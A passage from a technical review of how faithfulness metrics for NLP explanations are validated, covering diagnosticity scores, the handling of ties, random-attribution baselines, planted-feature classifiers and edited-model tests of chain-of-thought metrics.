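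Ties may also have lowered the diagnosticity of the fraction of tokens metric, since both attributions get the worst score when neither order of removal ever flips the prediction. It is unknown how much its 67.62% would rise if ties received half credit. Raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency should rarely produce ties, because they are averages of differences between probabilities, and two attributions seldom get exactly the same average unless they pick the same tokens.

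Zaman and Srivastava's scores under the new rule are consistent with this. On their pairs from edited models, they compared yes-or-no metrics with versions that measure how far a probability falls. One yes-or-no metric replaces a language model's written reasoning with dots and checks whether the model's answer changes. On a fact-checking task, it scored 0.500, while its probability-based version scored 0.828. Across four metrics and four tasks, the yes-or-no versions all scored between 0.444 and 0.571, and the probability-based versions did better in 12 of the 16 comparisons.

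Giving ties half credit hides the difference between a metric that ties on every pair and one that never ties but is wrong half the time, since both score 0.500. Neither is useful, but only the second will mislead people who trust it. If a paper reports the shares of wins, losses and ties, readers can apply whichever rule for ties they prefer.

### Scores below one half

A year after the first results, Zhao and Aletras reported much lower diagnosticity scores for what look like the same two metrics, 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency. These scores are averages over four datasets, two of which Chan and colleagues had not used. But the gap is just as wide on the two shared datasets, where both papers used BERT.

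| | Raw version, Chan and colleagues | Normalised version, Zhao and Aletras |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 75.38% | 40.9% |
| Comprehensiveness, AG News | 74.23% | 41.6% |
| Sufficiency, Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 71.03% | 38.4% |
| Sufficiency, AG News | 70.42% | 38.5% |

A difference of more than 30 points is far too large to be sampling error. It also matters because a metric that picks the real attribution in 40% of pairs is hard to recommend.

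Normalising is the obvious suspect, and the division itself can be cleared at once. Both members of a pair explain the same prediction on the same input, so the classifier's drop from the full input to an empty one, $d_0$, is the same number for both. Write $C(u)$ and $C(v)$ for the two comprehensiveness scores. After normalisation their difference is

$$\frac{C(u)}{d_0} - \frac{C(v)}{d_0} = \frac{C(u) - C(v)}{d_0}$$

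Since $d_0$ is positive, this has the same sign as before, so the same explanation wins. Normalised sufficiency subtracts a fraction with the same denominator from 1. This reverses the order of the scores, but higher now counts as better, so the winner doesn't change. The same holds for averages over the five lengths, because all five share one $d_0$.

Carton and colleagues set negative scores to zero before dividing, which can change the diagnosticity result. Suppose that removing the real attribution's rationale raises the predicted class's probability by 0.02, and removing the random one raises it by 0.05. The raw scores are −0.02 and −0.05, so the real attribution wins. With the floor, both scores are zero, and the strict rule counts the tie as a failure. The same can happen with sufficiency when the classifier is at least as confident on each rationale alone as on the full text. Carton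 and colleagues found similar trends with and without the floor, but they were averaging scores for human rationales, so ties did not count as failures.

When scores are averaged over several lengths, the floor can reverse a result. For example, with two lengths, one attribution might have raw scores of 0.12 and 0.12, and the other −0.20 and 0.30. The raw averages are 0.12 and 0.05. The floor turns −0.20 into zero, which raises the second average to 0.15 and reverses the order. Such reversals can help either attribution, so it isn't obvious that they would push a score below one half.

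Clipping the final result at 1 could also add ties, although Zhao and Aletras's printed formulas include only the floor. The undefined case, where $d_0$ is zero, could also lower the score, because the strict rule would count a failure if a program returned zero for both attributions or an error value that fails every comparison.

A metric that ranks real scores above random ones as often as the reverse has a strict score of $(1-t)/2$, where $t$ is the share of pairs that tie. It would therefore score 0.394 if 21% of pairs tied, and 0.349 if 30% did. A metric with either score but fewer ties ranked random scores above real ones more often than the reverse, while one with more ties did the opposite. For ties alone to lower a score from 75.38% to 40.9%, about 46% of all pairs would have to tie, if ties replaced wins and losses in equal proportion. That seems a lot, since a tie on the average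 normally requires a tie at all five lengths, but Zhao and Aletras do not report how often their metrics tied. Ties also affect their main comparison, in which soft comprehensiveness scored 0.529 and the ordinary metric 0.394. If the ordinary metric tied in 27% of pairs and the soft one in none, giving half credit for ties would remove that lead.

At least some of the losses were real. Zhao and Aletras print three texts with the scores of a real and a random attribution, using the top 20% of tokens as the rationale. On an abstract about the blood-pressure drug aliskiren, DeepLift had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.813 and the random attribution 0.853. On a news report about the American softball team, integrated gradients had 0.186 and the random attribution 0.194. They suggest that repeated words such as "from" and "in" took up places in DeepLift's rationale, while the random one was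 more varied, and that integrated gradients spread its scores so evenly that its top tokens hardly stood out. Both ideas are plausible, but three chosen texts cannot show how common either problem is, and neither idea explains why Chan and colleagues did not have the same trouble on AG News.

### What else differed between the two papers

The most interesting remaining difference is probably the choice of attribution methods. For about a third of their pairs, Chan and colleagues drew LIME or word omission, which both alter the text much as comprehensiveness does. Zhao and Aletras used five methods, none of which alters the text: attention, attention scaled by its gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift.

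Only integrated gradients appears in both papers. For this method, Zhao and Aletras report a normalised comprehensiveness diagnosticity of 53.5% on the Treebank and 43.5% on AG News. These figures don't strictly contradict the earlier averages. Integrated gradients, in its two versions, supplied about a third of Chan and colleagues' pairs. If it did no better there, their other four methods would have needed to average about 86% on the Treebank and 90% on AG News to produce the published averages. Chan and colleagues give no results by method, so readers can't check whether the other methods scored that high.

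Both papers started from the same pretrained version of BERT, and their classifiers reached similar F1 scores, where 1 is perfect (0.917 and 0.904 on the Treebank, 0.946 and 0.936 on AG News). But Chan and colleagues trained for up to ten passes over the data with batches of 32 texts, while Zhao and Aletras trained for three passes with batches of eight. Two classifiers of equal accuracy can still react differently when tokens are removed, though neither paper examines this.

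Sampling can't have mattered much, because the methods have about equal weight within each paper and Chan and colleagues' random draws add only about a point of error.

Implementation is harder to judge. "Removing" a token can mean deleting it and closing the gap, or replacing it with something neutral. Zhao and Aletras describe their empty input as a sequence of zeros. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines deletion and insertion metrics, which remove or restore features in order of their scores, and finds that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to what replaces the removed features. This result concerns rankings of methods and doesn't show that replacement caused the gap between these two papers, but it makes implementation reasonable to check.

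The sources do not show which of these differences was responsible, or whether several were. A fairly easy experiment could narrow down the cause. It would score one golden set with both the raw and the normalised formulas, keep everything else fixed, and count wins, losses and ties for each method. If the raw formula gave 75% and the normalised one 40%, the cause would be the floor or the code around it. If both gave 40%, the cause would be the attributions, the classifier or the way of removing tokens.

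### Winning on average while losing most pairs

Diagnosticity ignores the size of each win or loss, so even a true win rate below one half, with no ties, would not show that real attributions are worse than random ones on average.

Take ten invented pairs scored by comprehensiveness. In four of them the real attribution beats the random one by 0.5, and in the other six it loses by 0.05. The metric prefers the real attribution in 4 of 10 pairs, so the estimated diagnosticity is 0.4. The mean difference is

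$$\frac{4 \times 0.5 - 6 \times 0.05}{10} = \frac{2.0 - 0.3}{10} = 0.17$$

which is a clear advantage for the real attributions. Reversing the signs gives the opposite case, with a diagnosticity of 0.6 and a mean difference of −0.17.

A pattern like this could arise if a classifier were so sure of most predictions that removing a few tokens barely changed them. Tiny differences would then decide most comparisons, and the real attribution could lose many of them while still producing large gains on the few texts where the rationale mattered. The softball report is one such small loss, by 0.008, and it counts as much as a win by 0.5. Whether the rest of Zhao and Aletras's data looked like this is unknown, because a win rate cannot be converted into a mean difference or vice versa.

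The mean difference matters when comparing attribution methods by their average scores, and the metric in the example would serve quite well for that. But a win rate of 0.4 is a serious warning if the metric is meant to catch individual bad explanations. DeYoung and colleagues published averages for long film reviews in which LIME did clearly better than random scores, but those averages don't show how many reviews had random scores that beat LIME.

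## Whether random attributions can stand in for unfaithful ones

Anyone who blames a metric for its low diagnosticity is trusting the golden set, and the argument for building that set from random scores has three premises:

1. Random scores have no connection with how the model reached its prediction.
2. The scores from an attribution method are nearly always more faithful than random scores.
3. A metric that can tell real attributions from random ones can also tell which of two real attributions is more faithful.

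Chan and colleagues argue for the claims about random scores and attribution methods. They never state the claim about two real attributions, but without it their results would not help anyone choose between LIME and integrated gradients.

### Lucky draws

Chan and colleagues define an unfaithful explanation as one that is "completely irrelevant to the underlying decision making process" of the classifier. Random attributions are drawn without consulting the model, but they can still be faithful by chance, because faithfulness depends on the scores themselves and not on how they were produced. If a random draw happens to give its highest scores to the words that the classifier used, it describes the classifier accurately.

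The invented film review from earlier gives an idea of how often this matters. Suppose the classifier uses only the three sentiment words among the review's 20 tokens, and that the more faithful attribution is the one with more of these words in its top three. There are 1,140 possible sets of three tokens, so we can count how many contain more sentiment words than the top three of a given real attribution.

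| Sentiment words in the real attribution's top three | Chance that a random top three contains more |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4.6% |
| 0 | 40.4% |

A random attribution is almost never more faithful by luck than the real one it is paired with, provided the real one is good. The risk becomes a problem when the real attribution has missed most of what the classifier used, and it grows with longer rationales. The objection that random attributions can be faithful by luck is therefore weak on its own, and its strength depends on how good attribution methods are, which is an empirical question.

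### When random scores do as well

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT classifiers on six sets of reviews: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, IMDB, Yelp, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They tested each classifier on reviews from its own source and on out-of-domain reviews from two others. They scored five attribution methods and a random baseline on normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with higher scores better on both.

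Faithfulness scores went up in many cases on unfamiliar text, although explanations were expected to become less faithful there. With the classifier trained on Yelp, DeepLift's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on the Treebank and 0.23 on IMDB. The random baseline rose too, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's lead was about 0.04 each time. The scores probably rose because removing almost any words disturbed the classifier more on unfamiliar text, not because DeepLift's explanations had improved.

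In some cases the random baseline drew level with real methods or beat them.

| Trained on → tested on | Metric | Random | Attention | DeepLift | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments → pantry | Comprehensiveness | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Yelp → Treebank | Sufficiency | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
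| Pantry → music | Sufficiency | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Pantry → pantry | Sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

The last row is in-domain. Across the full results, the random baseline won 11 of its 120 out-of-domain comparisons with real methods and tied 7, to two decimal places. In the 60 in-domain comparisons, it won 4 and tied 2. The real methods therefore do only a little worse against the baseline on out-of-domain text. The method and the classifier seem to matter more, since all 15 of the baseline's wins came against DeepLift or plain attention, on classifiers trained on Amazon reviews. Scaled attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, beat the baseline every time.

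These figures are averages over whole test sets, so they do not give the share of texts on which random scores were more faithful, which is what ε limits. They were also computed with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the metrics that Chan and colleagues recommend. If these metrics measure faithfulness correctly, DeepLift explains some Amazon classifiers no better than random numbers do, and a golden set that includes DeepLift has a large ε. Otherwise, the recommended metrics can score random numbers above a genuine attribution when averaged over thousands of reviews.

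The damage to the original diagnosticity scores is limited, because their golden sets contained neither DeepLift nor attention. Integrated gradients, the only method both papers used, never scored below the random baseline. The assumption that a method's attributions are "nearly always more faithful" than random ones may well hold for integrated gradients on a film-review classifier but not for DeepLift on an Amazon one, so a researcher has to check it for each method and classifier.

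Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend such a check. They would trust an attribution method on out-of-domain text only if it scores above the random baseline, and they read a bigger gap as a sign of greater faithfulness. This is sensible advice, but it tests whether real attributions are better than random ones. Using a golden set to grade the metric means assuming that they are, and nobody can do both with the same metric and the same pairs.

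### The clinical abstract

The aliskiren abstract from Zhao and Aletras shows how hard it is to tell whether the metric or the attribution is at fault when a random rationale scores higher. The abstract reports on 25 dialysis patients treated with the drug, and the classifier has to infer how a treatment compared with an alternative on some outcome. DeepLift's rationale, which repeats "aliskiren" and some prepositions, scored slightly lower than a more varied random one on normalised comprehensiveness. It scored higher on normalised sufficiency, 0.159 to 0.116, so the same pair counts as a failure for the first metric and a success for the second.

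"Aliskiren" is the subject of the study, so DeepLift correctly selected it. Zhao and Aletras suspect that the prepositions got high scores because BERT-like models mix information between neighbouring tokens, so that "in" takes on some of the meaning of the drug name beside it. If so, several of the tokens DeepLift selected carried nearly the same information, while the random sample covered more of the abstract. The random rationale might then really have been the better account of what the classifier used.

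The classifier's confidence may instead have dropped simply because a fifth of the text was missing. The random rationale's normalised comprehensiveness was 0.853, which means that removing a random fifth of the tokens lowered the classifier's confidence by 85% as much as an empty input would. A random fifth of the abstract is unlikely to have held that much of the evidence. Zhao and Aletras warn that a classifier never saw such broken texts in training, so it may process them differently from the full text.

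*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this worry part of its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful with respect to a set of changes to the input if its scores predict the effects of those changes and training prepared the model for inputs changed that way. Ordinary training does not prepare a classifier for texts with deleted words, so under this definition the deletion scores could not settle the question about the abstract for either side.

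Ordinary comprehensiveness did worse on abstracts of this kind than on any other data in the study. It scored the real attribution above the random one in only 31.5% of pairs, while soft comprehensiveness did so in 62.8%. In at least three pairs out of ten, then, only the soft metric scored the real attribution higher. These pairs should count in its favour only if the real attributions were more faithful than the random ones.

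### Easy pairs and close contests

Even if real attributions always beat random ones, a metric could still be good at telling real attributions from random ones and bad at choosing between two real ones. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's averages for the Treebank, with a classifier trained on the same source, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, DeepLift had 0.25, and input times gradient and integrated gradients both had 0.26. These three methods differ from random scores by 0.06 or 0.07 but from one another by 0.01 or less, so choosing among them requires detecting a much smaller difference.

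Some real methods differ by more than this. Scaled attention scored 0.39 on the same lines, which puts it further from integrated gradients than integrated gradients is from noise. But a metric doesn't need to be very discerning to distinguish methods that differ so much.

A small gap is also the less worrying problem, because averaging over more texts helps with it. The more serious problem is that random scores err in no particular direction, whereas attribution methods err systematically. Attention weights that hide a classifier's reliance on "he" and "she" are wrong in the same way on every text, yet they look reasonable. A metric can reliably reject random attributions and still reward systematic errors like this one, and no number of random pairs would reveal it.

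### Deletion on both sides

Sometimes a metric and an attribution method share a habit. Chan and colleagues compute the word-omission score of token $i$ as

$$p(x) - p(x \setminus \{i\})$$

which is also the comprehensiveness of a rationale that consists of token $i$ alone. Word omission ranks first whichever token has the highest value, so no attribution can beat it on one-token comprehensiveness.

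This matters in practice because the Treebank's lines are short, averaging 18 tokens. Both 1% and 5% of 18 are less than one token, so software that rounds up removes a single token at two of the five rationale lengths being averaged. At those two lengths, word omission must match or beat random scores, so the result is not evidence of faithfulness. This guarantee does not hold for longer rationales, because deleting several words together can have a different effect from deleting each alone. LIME has a similar but weaker advantage because it derives its scores from many altered copies of the text.

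Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe a case in which deleting one feature at a time fails to show which features matter. A model's output depends on whether at least one of two features is present, and the input contains both, so removing either one changes nothing. If the features are words, word omission scores both at zero, and one-token comprehensiveness gives zero to a rationale that names either of them. The method and the metric agree, but both miss the only two words that affect the output. Removing both words would change the output, so comprehensiveness averaged over several rationale lengths is less prone to this error than word omission.

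We can put a limit on how much this circularity inflated the published scores. Word omission and LIME supplied about a third of the pairs. Suppose that comprehensiveness won every one of those. Its average of 76.69% with BERT would then require it to have preferred the gradient-based attributions in

$$\frac{0.7669 - 1/3}{2/3} \approx 65\%$$

of their pairs. The same sum gives 60% for sufficiency. These are the lowest possible values, up to the randomness of the draw, so shared deletion cannot explain the whole result. It could easily explain the three-point difference between the two metrics.

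### What failing an easy test shows

Random pairs are still useful for ruling out metrics. A metric that cannot tell a real attribution from random numbers should not be used to judge between two real ones, though passing this test does not prove that it can make the finer distinction. Chan and colleagues hypothesize that a metric is diagnostic "only if" it can clearly separate real attributions from random ones.

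That is a good answer to the complaint that random pairs are easy. It does not help against the evidence from Amazon reviews, because a metric that prefers the random scores has failed only if the real attribution was better. It also does not justify ranking the metrics that pass. If the 2022 results are treated as a pass-or-fail test, the single-token flip fails, since it stays close to chance even with half credit for ties, and the other five metrics pass. The results give little reason to expect that comprehensiveness would still score higher than sufficiency if both attributions in each pair were real.

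A harder test needs pairs of explanations in which neither is random and we know which is more faithful. Researchers have arranged this by deciding in advance what the model will rely on.

### Planted words

Zhou and colleagues do this by changing the data before they train the classifier. With two classes, they keep each example's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the original content doesn't help predict the new label. Next they plant a feature that depends on the new label. If the trained classifier clearly beats the limit, it must be using the planted feature.

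In their text experiment they took 12,000 beer reviews and gave them random labels. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A classifier with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only have done by reading the articles. A correct attribution should therefore put almost all of its weight on them. Zhou and colleagues measured the share as

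$$\frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $F$ is the set of articles. Attention gave the articles 8.6% of its weight. They made up 7.9% of the words, so spreading the weight evenly would have done nearly as well. Over eleven training runs the average was 10.3%.

In a second version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. One trained classifier put its attention on exactly those words, which would have looked impressive on its own, but over eleven runs the share of attention on those words averaged 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. SHAP, which divides the model's output among the features as if they were players in a game, did best of five methods on bird photographs with planted blurs, watermarks and similar marks. On average, it put 69% of its attribution in the altered region when that region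 covered 40% of the picture.

These results are a second piece of evidence against the premise about real attributions, and they don't depend on comprehensiveness or sufficiency. On the beer reviews, attention was barely better than chance, which we know because of how the labels were made.

Zhou and colleagues graded attribution methods, not metrics, but they advise anyone who proposes a new attribution metric to calibrate it on data like theirs first. A golden set would be simple to build. For each beer review, $u$ would give high scores to the articles and $v$ would give the same scores to words such as "hoppy" and "refreshing". The classifier does not use those words, so $u$ is known to be more faithful and ε is close to zero, even though a human reader would prefer $v$. A good metric should rank $u$ above $v$.

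Deletion metrics might still fail on such pairs. A 100-word review contains about eight articles, all of which give the classifier the same signal. Removing the top 5% of tokens leaves three articles, which may be enough to keep the classifier's confidence high. The correct rationale would then have a comprehensiveness near zero at 5% and would score higher than the other rationale only at 10%. This result would be useful to know about the metric, but how far it would apply to ordinary classifiers is less clear, since they seldom depend on a single planted signal.

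### Two copies that agree for different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava get explanations with a known order of faithfulness by editing copies of a language model to give the same answer for different reasons. They call this approach causal diagnosticity and use it on four tasks. In the main experiments, they "edit" the model by putting the new fact at the start of the prompt.

| Task | Example | Difference between the copies | Shared answer |
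|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher in one copy and a lawyer in the other | No |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to …? | The capital of France is Paris in one copy and Lyon in the other | France |
| Object counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | One copy treats the apple as an animal and the dog as a fruit | 2 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood? | Baldwin has three children in one copy and four in the other; Eastwood has seven | No |

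In the analogy task, Paris is a city in France in both copies. An explanation that mentions only this fact is faithful to both, so the metric has to score the pair against the copy in which Paris is no longer the capital.

They tested six metrics. Four of these alter the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, and Adding Mistakes replaces a word with one that makes the text nonsensical. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, which should not affect the answer, so a smaller fall is better for this metric. Simulatability measures whether a second, smaller model predicts the answer better when given the explanation. CC-SHAP compares how much each input token contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. It also works on post-hoc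 explanations, which are given after the answer, so it appears twice in the results.

The two models were Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The table gives the diagnosticity of each metric, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Task and model | Filler Tokens | Early Answering | Adding Mistakes | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP, chain of thought | CC-SHAP, post-hoc | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
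| Fact-checking, Qwen | 0.828 | 0.756 | 0.534 | 0.556 | 0.559 | 0.554 | 0.501 |
| Fact-checking, Gemma | 0.893 | 0.838 | 0.427 | 0.525 | 0.598 | 0.540 | 0.507 |
| Analogy, Qwen | 0.561 | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.535 | 0.318 | 0.345 | 0.501 |
| Analogy, Gemma | 0.810 | 0.859 | 0.639 | 0.430 | 0.939 | 0.898 | 0.501 |
| Object counting, Qwen | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.614 | 0.425 | 0.539 | 0.551 | 0.499 |
| Object counting, Gemma | 0.843 | 0.724 | 0.579 | 0.385 | 0.506 | 0.466 | 0.500 |
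| Multi-hop, Qwen | 0.682 | 0.468 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.442 | 0.438 | 0.502 |
| Multi-hop, Gemma | 0.585 | 0.435 | 0.402 | 0.525 | 0.488 | 0.658 | 0.512 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that Filler Tokens is the most reliable metric overall. It is the only one that beats chance by a statistically significant margin on every task with both models. Of the 56 scores, 15 are below one half. These metrics apply to sentences, so we cannot compare their scores with those of comprehensiveness, but we would expect low scores from pairs in which both explanations are sensible and differ by a word or two.

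### How far the edits can be trusted

We know which of the two explanations is more faithful only if the edits worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava compared the perplexity of the two explanations under each edited copy, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to the model. The faithful explanation should have the lower perplexity. It did in nearly every pair for fact-checking, with the next-highest shares for multi-hop reasoning and object counting. It did in fewer than half the pairs for analogies, probably because the edits did not override what the models had learned about famous capitals. Zaman and Srivastava therefore call the analogy scores unreliable, including CC-SHAP's 0.939, the highest score in the table.

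They also varied the set-up, and the scores of Filler Tokens with Qwen changed a good deal.

| Set-up | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| One set of dots for the whole explanation, not one per character | 0.948 | 0.786 | 0.661 | 0.742 |
| Facts edited into the model's weights | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | not tested |
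| Explanations written by the model itself | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |

The improvement from fewer dots suggests that a long row of them disrupts the model for reasons unrelated to the explanation, much as removing a fifth of a text's words may disrupt a classifier. Replacing the dots with stars, dashes or dollar signs made little difference.

Editing the weights worked badly for fact-checking, where the success of the edits dropped by almost half, so the 0.498 there means little. But the same method improved the edits for object counting, where Filler Tokens still fell to chance.

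The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the published conclusion. In the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava used synthetic explanations, each constructed to mention the altered fact. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, Filler Tokens dropped to about chance everywhere and Paraphrasing scored highest, with 0.596 on fact-checking and 0.670 on multi-hop questions. Zaman and Srivastava report no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of explanation overall. They also found that the model's own explanations often failed to reflect the edit in the analogy and counting tasks, and when that happens nobody knows which of the two explanations is more faithful. Synthetic explanations are therefore needed to know the order, but people want to apply these metrics to explanations that models write themselves.

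The effect of model size varied by task. From the 7-billion to the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the score for Filler Tokens rose from 0.663 to 0.903 on object counting but fell from 0.934 to 0.218 on the analogies.

An earlier preprint of the paper reached the more pessimistic conclusion that no metric beat chance on every task with both models. Paraphrasing looked the most reliable in that version, with a significant lead in five of eight cases, but in the published version it is below one half in four of the eight. Giving ties half credit explains some of the change, such as Simulatability's rise from 0.013 to 0.501 on fact-checking with Qwen. It cannot explain Filler Tokens' rise from 0.280 to 0.893 with Gemma on the same task, because half credit would have raised that score only to 0.64 even if every pair the metric had failed to win was a tie. The published paper mentions that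 the results depend heavily on whether a rise in the answer's probability counts against an explanation or is treated the same as a fall. A change in that choice could have produced the reversal. Whatever the cause, the choice of formula still determined which metric won, even though the order of the explanations was known. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that cites this work, calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" because conclusions vary with the task and the model.

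### Known answers for attributions

Using two models that agree for different reasons could also work for feature attributions, with planted words in place of edited facts. One classifier would be trained to rely on one planted word and a second classifier on another. Both would then be given a text that contains the two words and leads them to predict the same class. A rationale that names either word would be faithful to the classifier that relies on it and unfaithful to the other. The two rationales would be equally short and sensible, so a metric could not pass by detecting noise.

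For ordinary models, in which nobody has planted anything, *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) estimates what influenced the model's answers. An auxiliary language model changes one concept in a question, such as a detail of a medical case, and a statistical model then estimates how strongly each concept influences the answers. An explanation is unfaithful to the extent that the concepts it presents as influential differ from those that were. On a test of social bias, some explanations hid the bias that had affected the answer. The method grades explanations, not metrics, but similar estimates could be used to order the explanations in a golden set of realistic pairs. Because these are estimates, some pairs would be ordered wrongly, and someone would again have to find out how many.

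## Why diagnosticity can fall as rationales grow longer

How well a metric can tell a more faithful explanation from a less faithful one depends partly on the length of the rationale. Most published diagnosticity scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from averages over five lengths, which hide how well the metrics work at each one. When Zhao and Aletras separated the lengths in 2023, faithfulness scores went up as rationales grew longer, but the metrics often became worse at distinguishing real attributions from random ones.

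### Higher scores, lower diagnosticity

The experiment used two datasets of short texts and two of long texts. SciBERT and RoBERTa are variants of BERT, and SciBERT was trained on scientific papers.

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Classifier | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Sentiment of a line from a film review | 18 | BERT | 0.904 |
| AG News | Topic of a news article | 36 | BERT | 0.936 |
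| MultiRC | Whether an answer fits a passage and a question | 305 | RoBERTa | 0.740 |
| Evidence Inference | Outcome of a trial, from its abstract | 363 | SciBERT | 0.823 |

Zhao and Aletras took attributions for each text from the same five methods as in their main experiment, plus a random attribution. They extracted rationales of increasing length from each attribution and computed normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency at each length.

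Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both tended to rise with rationale length, for the random attribution as well as the real ones. Sufficiency rises because a longer rationale resembles the full text more closely, as Zhao and Aletras point out, and comprehensiveness rises because removing a longer rationale leaves the classifier with less text. On the medical abstracts, comprehensiveness changed less with length. Zhao and Aletras suggest that the top 2% of tokens, about six out of 300, may already include everything relevant to the task, so removing more has little further effect.

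They expected diagnosticity to rise with length as well, but on the Treebank and AG News it rose at first and then fell for both metrics. Their explanation is that a random rationale above a certain length contains enough information to be hard for a real attribution to beat.

### Twenty tokens, three of them informative

Diagnosticity can fall as rationales grow longer even when the attribution is perfect. In a toy example, a text has 20 tokens, three of which carry all the evidence. The classifier predicts class A if its input contains at least two of those three, and another class otherwise. The perfect attribution ranks the three informative tokens first. A rationale gets a sufficiency score of 1 if the classifier still predicts class A from the rationale alone, and 0 otherwise.

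At k = 1 neither rationale is sufficient, so every pair ties. From k = 2 onwards the perfect attribution always scores 1, and it wins unless the random rationale also contains two informative tokens. The probability that it does is

$$P(k) = \frac{3\binom{17}{k-2} + \binom{17}{k-3}}{\binom{20}{k}}$$

The first term counts the random rationales with exactly two informative tokens, and the second counts those with all three. At k = 4 this gives (3 × 136 + 17)/4,845, or about 0.09. The strict win rate, which counts ties as failures, is therefore 0.91.

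| Rationale length k | Chance that the random rationale is sufficient | Strict win rate | With half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The same table holds for comprehensiveness in this model, because removing two of the three informative tokens leaves one, which is too few. A rationale therefore passes one test exactly when it passes the other.

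How ties are counted greatly changes the result for long rationales. Under the strict rule, the metric seems to fail completely at k = 20. With half credit, it falls to 0.5, the level of a coin flip. The half-credit score is a better description, because the metric cannot distinguish two rationales that both contain the whole text. Raw scores from a real classifier rarely tie exactly, so tiny differences decide most of these comparisons more or less at random, and the measured win rate should be closer to the last column.

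### What produces the rise and the fall

Diagnosticity rises at first because the shortest rationales contain too little evidence. One informative token is not enough for the classifier, so the metric cannot give a higher score to an attribution that found it. This can easily happen on the short lines of the Treebank.

Diagnosticity falls mainly because longer random rationales include more of the informative tokens by chance. If 3 of an input's 20 tokens are informative, a random rationale of k tokens contains 3k/20 of them on average, which is 0.6 at k = 4 and 1.5 at k = 10. At k = 10, a random rationale is sufficient half the time.

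At k = 20, the two rationales also become identical because both contain every token, so no metric can separate them, however bad the attribution is. This has little effect at shorter lengths. At k = 19, the random rationale matches the real one only one time in 20, yet the strict win rate is already 0. At 50% of the text, the longest length in the usual average, identical rationales are extremely rare.

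How quickly the win rate falls depends on how much of the evidence is redundant. If any one of the three informative tokens were enough for the prediction, the strict win rate for sufficiency would be 0.85 at k = 1, 0.49 at k = 4 and 0.11 at k = 10. For comprehensiveness, it would be 0 for k below 3, because the prediction changes only when all three tokens are removed. It would still be 0.89 at k = 10, because a random half of the text rarely includes all three.

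Zhao and Aletras's explanation therefore fits sufficiency better than comprehensiveness when a text repeats its evidence. If the diagnosticity of comprehensiveness falls early on such texts, a more likely reason is that removing many tokens disrupts the classifier's predictions regardless of which tokens are removed. Zhao and Aletras's curves can't distinguish these two causes, because a random rationale scores higher whether it contains the evidence or its removal merely damages the text.

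### Whether longer rationales deserve less trust

On MultiRC, both faithfulness scores are higher when rationales contain 30% of the tokens than when they contain 20%, but diagnosticity is lower. Zhao and Aletras take this to mean that the longer rationales are less trustworthy, and they warn that someone choosing a length by faithfulness scores might still prefer them.

The warning is sound, but the conclusion about the rationales doesn't follow. In the toy model, the perfect attribution's rationale at k = 10 still contains every token that the classifier uses. It also contains seven useless ones, which make it less concise. Diagnosticity falls from 0.91 at k = 4 to 0.50 at k = 10 because the random rationales improve.

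A good score is weaker evidence when the rationale is longer. Suppose a user thinks an attribution is equally likely to be perfect or random, and then finds that its rationale is sufficient. At k = 4, a perfect attribution always passes and a random one passes 9% of the time, so the probability that the attribution is perfect rises from 50% to 92%. At k = 10 it rises only to 67%, and at k = 20 it stays at 50%.

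The mistake in the MultiRC example is comparing scores across different lengths. A score of 0.8 at 30% may be less impressive than 0.7 at 20% if the scores of random rationales rise even more between those lengths. Comparing each score with that of a random rationale of the same length avoids this mistake and shows at which lengths the metric still separates the explanation's rationale from a random one.

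### Choosing a length, or averaging over several

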